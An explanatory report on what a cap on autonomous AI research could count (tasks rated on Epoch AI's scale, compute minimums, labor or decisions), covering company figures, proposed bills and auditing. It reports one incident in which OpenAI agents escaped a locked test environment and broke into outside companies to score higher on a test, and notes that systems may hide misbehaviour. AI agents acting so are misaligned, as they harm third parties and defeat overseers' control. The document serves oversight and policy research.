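# What to count in a cap on autonomous AI research: tasks, computing power, decisions or labor hours

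## What a cap on autonomous AI research has to count

A cap on autonomous AI research is a proposed kind of rule that would limit how much of the work of building AI systems can be left to AI agents working without people. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step work, such as writing code, starting an experiment, reading the results and picking what to try next. The companies that build the most capable models already use agents this way in their own research. OpenAI has announced that it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

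A cap on autonomous AI research needs a quantity to limit. A regulator could count research tasks, computing power, hours of labor, or consequential decisions, such as starting a major training run or releasing a model. The choice matters because the same laboratory can look mostly automated by one measure and mostly human by another.

### The stages of AI research

Research on AI runs in a loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) starts the loop with ideas. A researcher wonders whether a new technique would improve a model, or why a model behaves as it does, and decides which of many such questions deserves an experiment. The researcher then designs the experiment and builds it, which means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. (The paper treats building as part of design, but it helps to separate them because coding is where AI systems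 first proved useful.) Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run occupies many machines, and people watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Analysis of the results then suggests the next ideas.

At most frontier companies, two kinds of staff share this loop. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprising results, rank ideas and divide up computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, find efficiency gains and build datasets. Companies began using AI mainly for the engineering work. At the July 2025 workshop, one employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code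 it merged (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). AI may also be able to do some of the scientists' work. In an early experiment cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases better than human experts did.

None of this shows how much of the work is autonomous, meaning that an agent completes it with little or no human involvement. An engineer who asks a model for a function, rewrites half of it and runs the test has had assistance. If the same engineer sets a goal in the evening and finds forty finished experiments in the morning, the agent did the work autonomously. Most real cases fall between these two. Toner and colleagues chose not to separate AI that augments researchers from AI that replaces them, because workflows mix the two in complicated ways. That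 is a fair simplification for a survey of the field, but a regulator enforcing a cap could not make it, because the regulator would have to decide how much human involvement still counts as "little".

### A cap as a fraction

Written out, the quantity under the cap is a fraction:

autonomous share = autonomous part of the basis ÷ whole of the basis

A 20 percent cap on research tasks would allow agents to complete at most one task in five on their own. Applying the cap requires defining both which tasks are autonomous and which tasks count toward the total. Somebody has to decide whether a task is still autonomous if a person spent two minutes on the instructions or skimmed the result. They also have to decide whether the total covers all of the company's work or only its research, and whether it includes safety research and work by contractors.

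The choice of what to count can matter a lot, as a measure proposed by Chan and colleagues shows. Their "capital share" is a company's spending on computing power for research divided by its total research spending, including wages. The share is meant to rise as machines take over work from staff. But it also rises when the company pays for a larger training run or when chips get more expensive, even if staff are still doing the same work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity.

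A cap set as a share of total work also loosens as the total grows. Suppose a laboratory completes 1,000 tasks a month under a 20 percent cap, so that agents may do 200 of them. If the laboratory grows to 5,000 tasks, agents may do 1,000, whereas an absolute limit would have stayed at 200. A company can therefore raise its agents' allowance by expanding its research or by adding easy tasks that nobody needs. A share tightens when the total shrinks, so a company that lays off researchers may breach its cap without giving its agents any more tasks.

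If the total is the sum of human and autonomous work, as it would be with hours of labor, a cap of c lets agents do at most c/(1 − c) times as much work as people do. At 50 percent, agents may do as much as the human staff. At 90 percent they may do nine times as much, and at 99 percent, ninety-nine times as much. Raising the cap by nine percentage points, from 90 to 99 percent, therefore lets agents do eleven times as much work for the same amount of human work.

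### The two dangers

The idea of a cap comes from the worry that AI progress will outpace safety work and public institutions, and the worry that people will lose control of the research itself. Chan and colleagues organize their whole framework around these two worries.

The worry about speed comes from a feedback loop in which AI systems find improvements to AI software, the improved systems find more, and many copies work in parallel around the clock for as long as there is computing power to run them. Chan and colleagues doubt that everything would accelerate together, and uneven acceleration would do more harm. Progress on safety is harder to measure than progress on capabilities, partly because a system may hide its misbehavior, and work that is hard to measure may be hard to automate. Laws, retraining programs and public understanding would still change at the pace of people. But faster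 progress could leave the world safer if AI that can forecast attacks comes before AI that helps people build weapons.

Whether a rising autonomous share produces faster progress is disputed. Some participants in the 2025 workshop expected automation to compound into an explosion of capabilities. Others expected a plateau, or thought researchers would keep finding new kinds of work that only people could do. Another possibility follows from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science about systems with several bottlenecks. Suppose agents take over a fraction p of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and finish it instantly. People still need as long as before for the rest, so the whole project runs at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Automating half of the work can at most double the speed, while automating 90 percent can raise it at most tenfold and 99 percent at most a hundredfold.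 On this view, a laboratory could automate most of its research and speed up only modestly until agents took over some last human job, such as setting the direction of research. Chan and colleagues warn that this final step could speed up progress dramatically yet barely show in the measurements, which is a problem for a cap set as a percentage.

The other danger is a widening oversight gap. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by checking what AI systems produce. The gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They distinguish both from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff and tools a company could use for oversight. A company may have this capacity but not use it, out of carelessness or to save money.

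Automation can increase the oversight that AI research needs while reducing the oversight that people can provide. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions than people can review, and if progress speeds up, each decision carries higher stakes. Meanwhile, the company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge of the code they need to spot errors. Results may also become harder for any human to follow. In an extreme case, a handful of people could control the development of very dangerous systems with almost no one in a position to object.

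But automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and companies can monitor them continuously, which no human employee would tolerate. Better models may make fewer mistakes, and AI tools may do some of the checking. Researchers who no longer have to do routine coding could spend that time on oversight, though Chan and colleagues point out in a footnote that they could also spend it on making models more capable. This complicates the case for a cap, because a rule that counts an agent reviewing other agents' code the same as an agent training a new model would discourage some of the work that narrows the gap.

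### Where the demand comes from

The idea of limiting automated research moved from specialist papers into public debate in July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterward that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

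A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy lists 1,171 signatories, and Nolan counted over 1,200 by July 29. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

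The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not propose a cap, a percentage or anything to count. Others have been more specific. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written within about a week of the letter, proposes minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for safety research. Some scientists had earlier proposed a red line against AI systems improving themselves without human approval.

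### What the law says so far

As of December 5, 2026, no law, bill or published company policy appears to cap the autonomous share of AI research, on any basis.

The bill closest to a cap on autonomous AI research is the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives. Its three sponsors released an outline on November 19 that promised safety frameworks, incident reporting and government oversight (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the draft's most relevant passage, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could require companies to set bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, and to "maintain specified levels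 of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as, in effect, a power to ban fully automated AI research. It might also allow a partial cap if the regulator treated agents' labor as an input. But the quoted wording contains no percentage and doesn't specify what to count, and most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development.

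Other American proposals are bans. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Senator Bernie Sanders has unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Neither bill would need a fraction, though Khanna's would need a definition of self-improvement.

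The rules already in force mostly concern disclosure and risk management. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS that compares US state bills with foreign approaches, finds four recurring measures: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but not to report how much research their agents do.

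Chan and colleagues found that, as of March 2026, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's, for example, referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Crossing such a threshold calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't limit how much research a company then gives to the model. Amodei has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" as one of five principles for legislation. Because it specifies "full" self-improvement, this principle would still allow a great deal of partial automation.

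### Three tests for a count

No cap is in force, so there is no record of how companies behave under one. The evidence is mostly figures that companies and researchers produced for monitoring, not for judging a cap. Three tests help in using these figures to judge one.

A count is measurable if an outsider can check it. Companies hold nearly all the relevant data and may have commercial reasons not to share it. Chan and colleagues also think a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and they suggest that independent third parties corroborate the numbers. Companies probably already track figures on computing power closely, for example, but disclosing them would reveal a lot to competitors.

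A company can game a count if it can meet the limit without changing the work. It might have an employee glance at each finished task and call the task assisted, or inflate the total against which autonomous work is measured. Monitoring figures are little evidence of how easily a count can be gamed, because no one has yet had to keep them under a limit. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another, a protection that a cap on a single number lacks.

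Finally, a count is risk-relevant if it changes when either danger changes. If agents take over a thousand routine formatting jobs, their share of tasks may rise while speed and oversight stay about the same. An agent that takes over the choice of research direction may add only one task to the count, even if it affects speed or oversight much more.

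## Tasks: Epoch AI's list of AI research work

A cap on tasks needs a list of tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic now draw on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the research work of a frontier company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled the list in June 2026 from earlier literature and their own brainstorming, for use in forecasting. Most forecasts of when AI will automate AI research extend a trend in something easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of task a model can complete, but these trends leave out much of the job. A test can establish that a model can fine-tune a small language model, but the job also includes work such as coordinating five projects across a million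 lines of code with no clear criterion for success. With a list of tasks, forecasters could check which parts of the job a rising test score covers and track the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. A task-based cap would limit that fraction, although Epoch AI doesn't propose a limit.

### Why the US occupational database was too coarse

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills each requires. For example, they have used it to estimate how many American workers language models could affect. The closest entry to a researcher at a frontier AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

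Almost everything an AI engineer does fits that description. Under a 20 percent cap on these 15 tasks, agents could take over three of them. But if a laboratory handed agents all of its coding, debugging and machine maintenance, a regulator might have to count that as only one of the 15 tasks, or less than 7 percent. Epoch AI says the task descriptions are vague because the database's designers created it before large language models existed and meant it to cover the whole US economy.

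Epoch AI's own categories follow the steps of research: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Epoch AI divides each category into subcategories, and those into tasks. "Run", for instance, has three subcategories: monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the models that serve customers stable. A cap on research would probably have to leave out the work for customers, so a regulator would need to trim even a list made for this field before using it.

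Denain and colleagues also considered grouping the tasks by stage of model development, but some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would then have appeared under several stages. This overlap would make a forecast untidy, and under a cap it would mean counting the same work several times.

### The rating scale, level by level

The task of monitoring runs is an example of how the ratings work. Epoch AI describes it as watching training and test runs, catching problems as they emerge and correcting the run. In practice, an engineer follows graphs of the model's errors, notices a sudden jump or a failed machine, and may have to restart the run from an earlier saved copy. The examples on the right are hypothetical.

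| Level | Epoch AI's definition | Monitoring a training run overnight |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | Engineers watch the graphs in shifts |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, but the work stays the same | An engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model condenses the logs, and the engineer finds the fault and repairs it |
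| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | On request, an agent traces a fault and writes a repair, and the engineer decides whether to restart from a saved copy |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy, then looks in on it and approves its repairs |
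| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The agent keeps the run healthy, and nobody looks at its repairs |

At level 3 the engineer still gives instructions step by step. At level 4 the agent gets a goal and works out the steps, and at level 5 the engineer no longer checks the work. Only level 5 fits the strict meaning of autonomous work, but the difference between levels 4 and 5 can be very small. An engineer who scrolls through eleven repairs and clicks "approve" has kept the task at level 4. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Epoch AI's definition of that level doesn't require the person to understand what they approve.

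Monitoring also has parts that agents may learn at different speeds. Watching a graph all night suits a machine. Deciding to discard two days of training because a curve looks odd takes experience, and a mistake is expensive. A single rating for monitoring would have to average these two skills.

### From ratings to a cap

To turn the ratings into a cap, a regulator would pick a cut-off level, k, and count:

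autonomous share = number of tasks at level k or higher ÷ number of tasks on the list

The cut-off greatly changes the result, as figures from Anthropic show. The company published them in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using Epoch AI's scale. According to Bodkin and colleagues' account of the figures, Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work as of August 2026, and more than 90 percent is at "collaborates" or higher. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

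Anthropic made these figures for monitoring, and Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which such a measure would trigger a limit. If a 20 percent cap had applied in August, the same work could have met or broken it, depending on the cut-off. With the cut-off at level 5, Anthropic would have used none of its allowance. At level 4, it would have been six percentage points over the cap. At level 3, its share would have been more than four and a half times the cap.

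The figures also imply that at least 64 percent of the work was at exactly level 3, one step below "leads". A cap with the cut-off at level 4 would therefore depend heavily on how raters distinguish close direction from supervision. If a stricter rater moved a quarter of that work up a level, the share at or above the cut-off would rise from 26 percent to about 42 percent, even if nothing had changed in the laboratory.

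The share of work that Claude led rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent six months later, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A cap that counted only level 5 work would still have counted nothing at the end of that period. A cut-off at level 4 would have caught the rise, but it would also have restricted work that people supervise and correct. If the concern is speed, level 4 seems the better choice, because research runs almost as fast when a person spends five minutes approving a day's work as when nobody does. The line between levels 4 and 5 matters more for oversight, provided that the person really checks the work.

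### What OpenAI counted under the same categories

Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale but drew up its own list of tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI left out the ratings and used Epoch AI's six categories of work to sort the output of the coding agents in its research organization. It measured that output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

The agents' output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January and kept growing. Technical help and monitoring runs also rose notably, while high-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

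The token count can't establish that people still do nearly all the planning, because plans are short. A decision to abandon a line of research fits into one sentence, whereas the code for a minor experiment can run to thousands of lines. Even if agents did all of a laboratory's planning, it might take up only a small share of their tokens. OpenAI does report that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

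Tokens also measure effort, whether or not the effort succeeds. An agent that completes a repair on its sixth attempt may use six times as many tokens as one that succeeds on its first, though both have completed one task. A wordier model would raise the count too. The count also excludes human work. The growth in tokens for monitoring runs shows that agents do more monitoring than before, but a regulator would still not know how much of the monitoring people do, or whether the agents work at level 2 or level 5.

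So the two companies' figures can't be compared directly, though both come from the same June proposal. Anthropic's are closer to what a cap would need because they give a share of the work at each level.

### Who gives the ratings

Denain and colleagues call their own ratings "quite subjective" and suggest better methods, such as internal benchmarks or surveys of researchers. Surveys can also be unreliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff about their use of its model. METR concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. Its earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

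Anthropic based its newer figures on records instead. According to IT之家, it sampled about 15,000 research tasks from work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then examined how staff do each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

This has advantages over a survey, because a model can read far more records than a panel of people could and apply the same definitions throughout, and an auditor can run it again on the same records. But written records miss some human work. A researcher who thinks about a strange result during a long walk leaves no trace in Slack, so the model may overrate the agent's part. Under a cap, staff would have more reason to make the agent's part look smaller. They could type a comment every half hour, or break one broad request into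 eight narrow ones, to make the record look like close human direction. An agent could even draft the eight requests for the engineer to paste in.

Some cases would be hard to classify even if everyone were honest. OpenAI found that over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If an engineer steps in once during such a task, the work could be at level 4, where people correct the agent's course, or at level 3, where they direct it closely. The level depends on what the engineer did, which a count of interventions doesn't record.

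The judge in Anthropic's study is also the company's own product. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean developers' forum, says that to check the index, outsiders would need a common method across companies and a third party or another company's model to test the judge. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access like that of its internal risk teams, but it is less clear how much they could publish. Anthropic let METR share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A regulator with legal powers could see more, but the public and rival companies might still have to take a cap's central number on trust.

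### What counts as one task

The US database lists 15 tasks for a computer research scientist. Epoch AI lists over sixty for a frontier AI company, and the most detailed level of Anthropic's list has 378. All three describe more or less the same profession. A task has no natural size, so the work itself gives no basis for saying which list is right.

Epoch AI splits a task when its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. The list is also more detailed for work that calls for research taste, such as judging whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it. The extra detail is sensible for a forecast, but in a cap it would lower the autonomous share by adding entries for the work that people may keep doing longest.

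A company could do the same thing on purpose. If 12 of the 60 tasks on a list are at level 4 or higher, the share is exactly 20 percent. When agents take over one more, the share rises to 21.7 percent and the company is in breach. The company could then divide one task that people still do, such as choosing which experiments to scale up, into six smaller ones. The list would then have 65 tasks, and 13 of 65 is 20 percent again.

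Merging tasks can lower the automated share even more. If the company merges three of the automated tasks into a larger one that people still direct, the larger task may get a 3. That leaves 10 automated tasks out of 57, or 17.5 percent, so the company could automate another and stay within the cap.

Counting each piece of work, instead of each kind of work, would stop this trick. It would also give frequent tasks more weight, since a repair that staff carry out forty times a day would count forty times. But one person's afternoon of debugging could still be logged as one task or thirty, depending on how often somebody opened a new ticket, and a company could increase its count of human tasks just by asking staff to open more tickets.

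A regulator could also write the list and forbid companies to alter it. This is probably the best defense, and it would work for a year or so before the list started to go out of date.

### When the work itself changes

Automation changes which tasks exist. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. On a fixed list, "help colleagues at office hours" would be hard to rate, because agents don't take the team's place at the sessions but reduce the need for them by helping researchers directly.

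In a similar example from Epoch AI, human researchers write memos to summarize their main findings, but AI systems with other ways of passing on results may not need to. If agents took over a whole line of research and skipped the memos, a literal-minded rater would have to give memo writing a 0, since AI adds nothing to a task that nobody does. The recorded share would fall because agents had automated so much of the work. Removing memo writing from the list avoids this error, but somebody then has to decide every few months which human tasks have disappeared and which ones agents now do in another form.

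People also now do new kinds of work, such as writing instructions for groups of agents, comparing their results and looking into odd behavior. Adding these tasks to the list enlarges the total, so the autonomous share can fall even while agents do as much research as before. If they are left off, the list misses a growing part of what the staff do. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

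Denain and colleagues add in a footnote that future AI systems may make progress by routes that don't resemble human research, in which case a list based on human workflows would miss that progress entirely. A forecaster could then revise the list. The problem would be worse for a cap, since the new kind of research might not be counted in either the autonomous part or the total. For instance, agents might breed thousands of slightly different training programs and keep whichever ones score best, without any hypotheses, written designs or analysis that a person would recognize. A regulator could count the whole process as one task, "run experiments", even though it replaced half of the other tasks on the list.

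### Weighting tasks by danger

Even a perfect list would count monitoring a run and choosing the company's research direction as one task each. The best reply is to give each task a weight, w, according to how dangerous it would be to leave it to agents:

weighted share = sum of w over the tasks at level k or higher ÷ sum of w over all tasks

Suppose 50 of the 60 tasks are routine and have a weight of 1, while the other 10 shape the research and have a weight of 10, for a total weight of 150. A laboratory that automates 40 routine tasks has an unweighted share of 67 percent but a weighted share of only 27 percent. A laboratory that automates only five of the research-shaping tasks has an unweighted share of 8 percent but a weighted share of 33 percent. A 30 percent cap would therefore stop only the first laboratory if tasks were unweighted, and only the second if they were weighted. Weighting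 also removes much of the gain from splitting tasks, as long as the pieces must share the original task's weight.

The weights would be hard to choose. Denain and colleagues concede that building a useful index from their list would require knowing which tasks AI must automate to set off an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI progress). Nobody knows this yet. A fixed weight for each task also assumes that the dangers add up, which is doubtful. An agent that monitors training runs is fairly harmless while people choose the runs, write the code and study the results. If agents do all of that too, no people remain in the process, and the same monitoring becomes much more dangerous. Two laboratories could have equal weighted shares even if one had automated tasks scattered across its departments and the other had a complete research cycle that ran without people.

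Some tasks could both narrow and widen the oversight gap. An agent that reviews other agents' code may narrow it, which argues for a low or even negative weight, but it also removes an occasion when a person would have read the code.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, suggest identifying the specific automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them after careful analysis. This avoids the need to put every task on one scale. If a company crosses a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. A shorter version of the proposal, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, says those resources could go to work that makes further automation safer and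 work that spreads the benefits of existing AI.

Applied to Epoch AI's list, such thresholds might let agents monitor ordinary runs at level 5 but hold them to level 3 when they choose which large runs to start. Padding the list with easy tasks would have no effect, because the thresholds don't depend on a total. A regulator also wouldn't need to decide how many formatting jobs equal one choice of research direction. People could still dispute the ratings and the boundaries of each activity, but ten activities are more manageable to argue over than 378, and inspectors could examine each of the ten in some depth.

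Somebody would have to choose those ten. The companies know the work best and hold the records, but they could freely automate any activity they kept off the list. A federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have less at stake but would also know less, and it would depend on the companies for much of its evidence. Outside experts disagree. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet some doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line around it. One said that the more concrete a line becomes, the further it gets from the intelligence explosion that people are worried about.

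Whoever sets the thresholds would also need to revise them often. The rise in Anthropic's share of work led by Claude took six months, while most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. Agents could therefore be doing most of an activity by the time its threshold applied, even if humans had seemed likely to keep doing it when officials began their analysis. Fist and colleagues warn in their shorter version that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible to carry out without preparation.

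## Total computing power: the AI Futures Project's minimum shares

Computing power, or compute, is an obvious alternative to counting tasks, because an hour on a given chip is the same in every laboratory, while the size of a task depends on who writes the list. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, suggested that the US government set two minimums for each frontier company. At least 70 percent of the company's compute would go to external inference, which means running finished models for customers. At least 25 percent would go to safety research that the company publishes, or to outside safety nonprofits. The group calls its proposals tentative and gives both percentages as examples.

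### How two minimums make a maximum

Together the minimums take up 95 percent of the compute. If c is the share left for capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable, then

c ≤ 1 − 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.05

This 5 percent has to cover training new models, running experiments and running the agents that help with both. A high enough minimum for either customers or safety would slow progress on its own, but the group combines the two to keep the rule feasible and safe. If the minimum for customers were 100 percent, the rule would become a pause, because a company would have to leave idle any computing power its customers didn't use. The group suggests such a pause as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

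The formula doesn't depend on who does the research. A company could comply while handing all of its capabilities research to unsupervised agents, as long as the agents and their experiments fit within the 5 percent. A company that banned agents would still break the rule if it used 6 percent of its compute on experiments that people designed and ran. The minimums are therefore a substitute for a cap on autonomy, and they affect the speed of research much more than the oversight gap. Agents with less compute would produce fewer experiments for people to review, but the rule doesn't require anybody to review them.

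*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a successor to the August proposal from the same group, describes a hypothetical company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 percent on customers. The August minimums would cut that company's capabilities compute by about 92 percent, to 5 percent of its total. But because the limit is a share, it allows more capabilities compute as the total grows. With about thirteen times as much total compute, the company could use as much for capabilities research as it did before the rule. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests an absolute limit on compute spending for AI research, set at either zero or 10 percent of companies' compute spending at the end of 2026.

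The total also needs a definition. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7 percent of the compute is idle, a category that covers spare machines, downtime and new racks that nobody has switched on yet. If idle machines counted toward the total, this company couldn't devote 95 percent to customers and safety even by giving up capabilities research entirely. A regulator would probably have to measure shares of the compute in use and check that the idle machines really were idle.

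Measured that way, the rule ties research to sales. A company has to use fourteen units of compute on customers for every unit it uses on capabilities (70 ÷ 5), so a laboratory with no customers could do no capabilities research. The company in the example would need to devote about 3.4 times as much compute to customers as before, probably at lower prices, and if there weren't enough demand, it would have to switch machines off.

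### Auditors, whistleblowers and logs

To enforce the minimums, the AI Futures Project would place auditors inside the companies with roughly the access of a privileged employee. They would check that the compute a company reports as serving customers actually does, and that nothing from it flows back into training. The group thinks interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might even be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh. This is plausible for large violations, since many engineers would notice if a tenth of the company's chips were not doing what the company reported.

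By November the group had worked out the accounting in more detail. In the web version of the successor proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have companies log every job that runs on their chips, with its owner, the type of chip, the hours it took and whether its output feeds into training. Chips differ in power, so the company would convert the hours into a common unit. It would then publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, with short descriptions of about 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research. The company would choose these projects at random in proportion to their compute, so a large mislabeled project would probably be drawn eventually. An auditor would verify the report.

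A log can only cover the machines that feed into it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore has auditors check the reported split and also make sure that the company has no compute they can't see. A model trained on machines rented through a partner, for instance, would not show up in the log.

Accuracy matters a great deal when the allowance is so small. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error is larger than the entire August allowance, and a company that reported using 5 percent could be using 11 percent. The same error would be much less damaging under the 15 percent cap that the successor proposal uses as its example.

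Auditors also need a legal right of access. One reader of the August post on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that METR's employee-level access at Anthropic, the only demonstrated example, is voluntary, so a company could narrow it as soon as an audit threatened to constrain training. Another compared this with banking, where the law gives examiners access that a bank can't really refuse. A reader in the same discussion pointed out that no US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, and that writing a federal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months even with a statute in place, though someone else replied that Congress can pass emergency bills within days. The AI Futures Project had written that the government could already require pacing with essentially no further preparation, which may be true technically but looks optimistic about the law.

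### Publication in place of a ruling on safety

The 25 percent minimum requires deciding what counts as safety research. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of this kind. A company also knows far more about its own projects than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes, inspired by the researcher Evan Hubinger, to let companies use this compute however they like as long as they publish the code and results.

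A company that used its safety compute to find a better training method would pay for the work and then have to publish it, so its competitors would get the method free. It would do better to spend that compute on safety and keep its capabilities work inside the private 5 percent. Auditors would only need to check that the company had published, which is far easier than judging each project's purpose. Publication would also let outsiders spot flagrant violations.

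But full publication could make the safety research worse. The most relevant experiments often use the company's newest models and production code, and a company that had to publish everything might run its experiments on older or simpler systems to protect its secrets. The group allows exceptions for code that would reveal the design of a model. Researchers could also ask the auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the unredacted records and make sure that any progress on capabilities was made public.

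Publishing a discovery removes the advantage it gives one company, but may also speed up the whole industry, including companies abroad. For domestic regulation, the group would require publication only of safety research. It thinks a requirement to publish all research is better suited to an international agreement.

Because of these uncertainties, the minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until the compute produced safety results without much progress on capabilities, and only then raise the minimum to about 25 percent. The group also considers an alternative in which companies keep the research private and auditors judge whether it is really about safety and how much the company could gain from applying its findings to new models.

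The later proposals again draw a line between capabilities and safety work. Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities compute if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. This approach is stricter than the August rule, which would accept mixed research as safety work if the company published it. It may also discourage companies from doing useful safety work that happens to improve their models.

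Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computation as negligible. That makes sense for a cap based on compute, but an agent may need only a few minutes of compute to choose a laboratory's research direction.

### What the model predicts

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of the minimums with its forecasting model, using separate runs for the median assumptions of two of its forecasters, identified in the post as Daniel and Eli. The team assumed that the rule takes effect when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which AI fully automates software engineering, and that companies then use the whole 5 percent for capabilities research. As of August, the team's median dates for Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030.

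The group also assumes that safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. If σ is the fraction of safety compute that spills over in this way, then

effective capabilities share = 5% + σ × 25%

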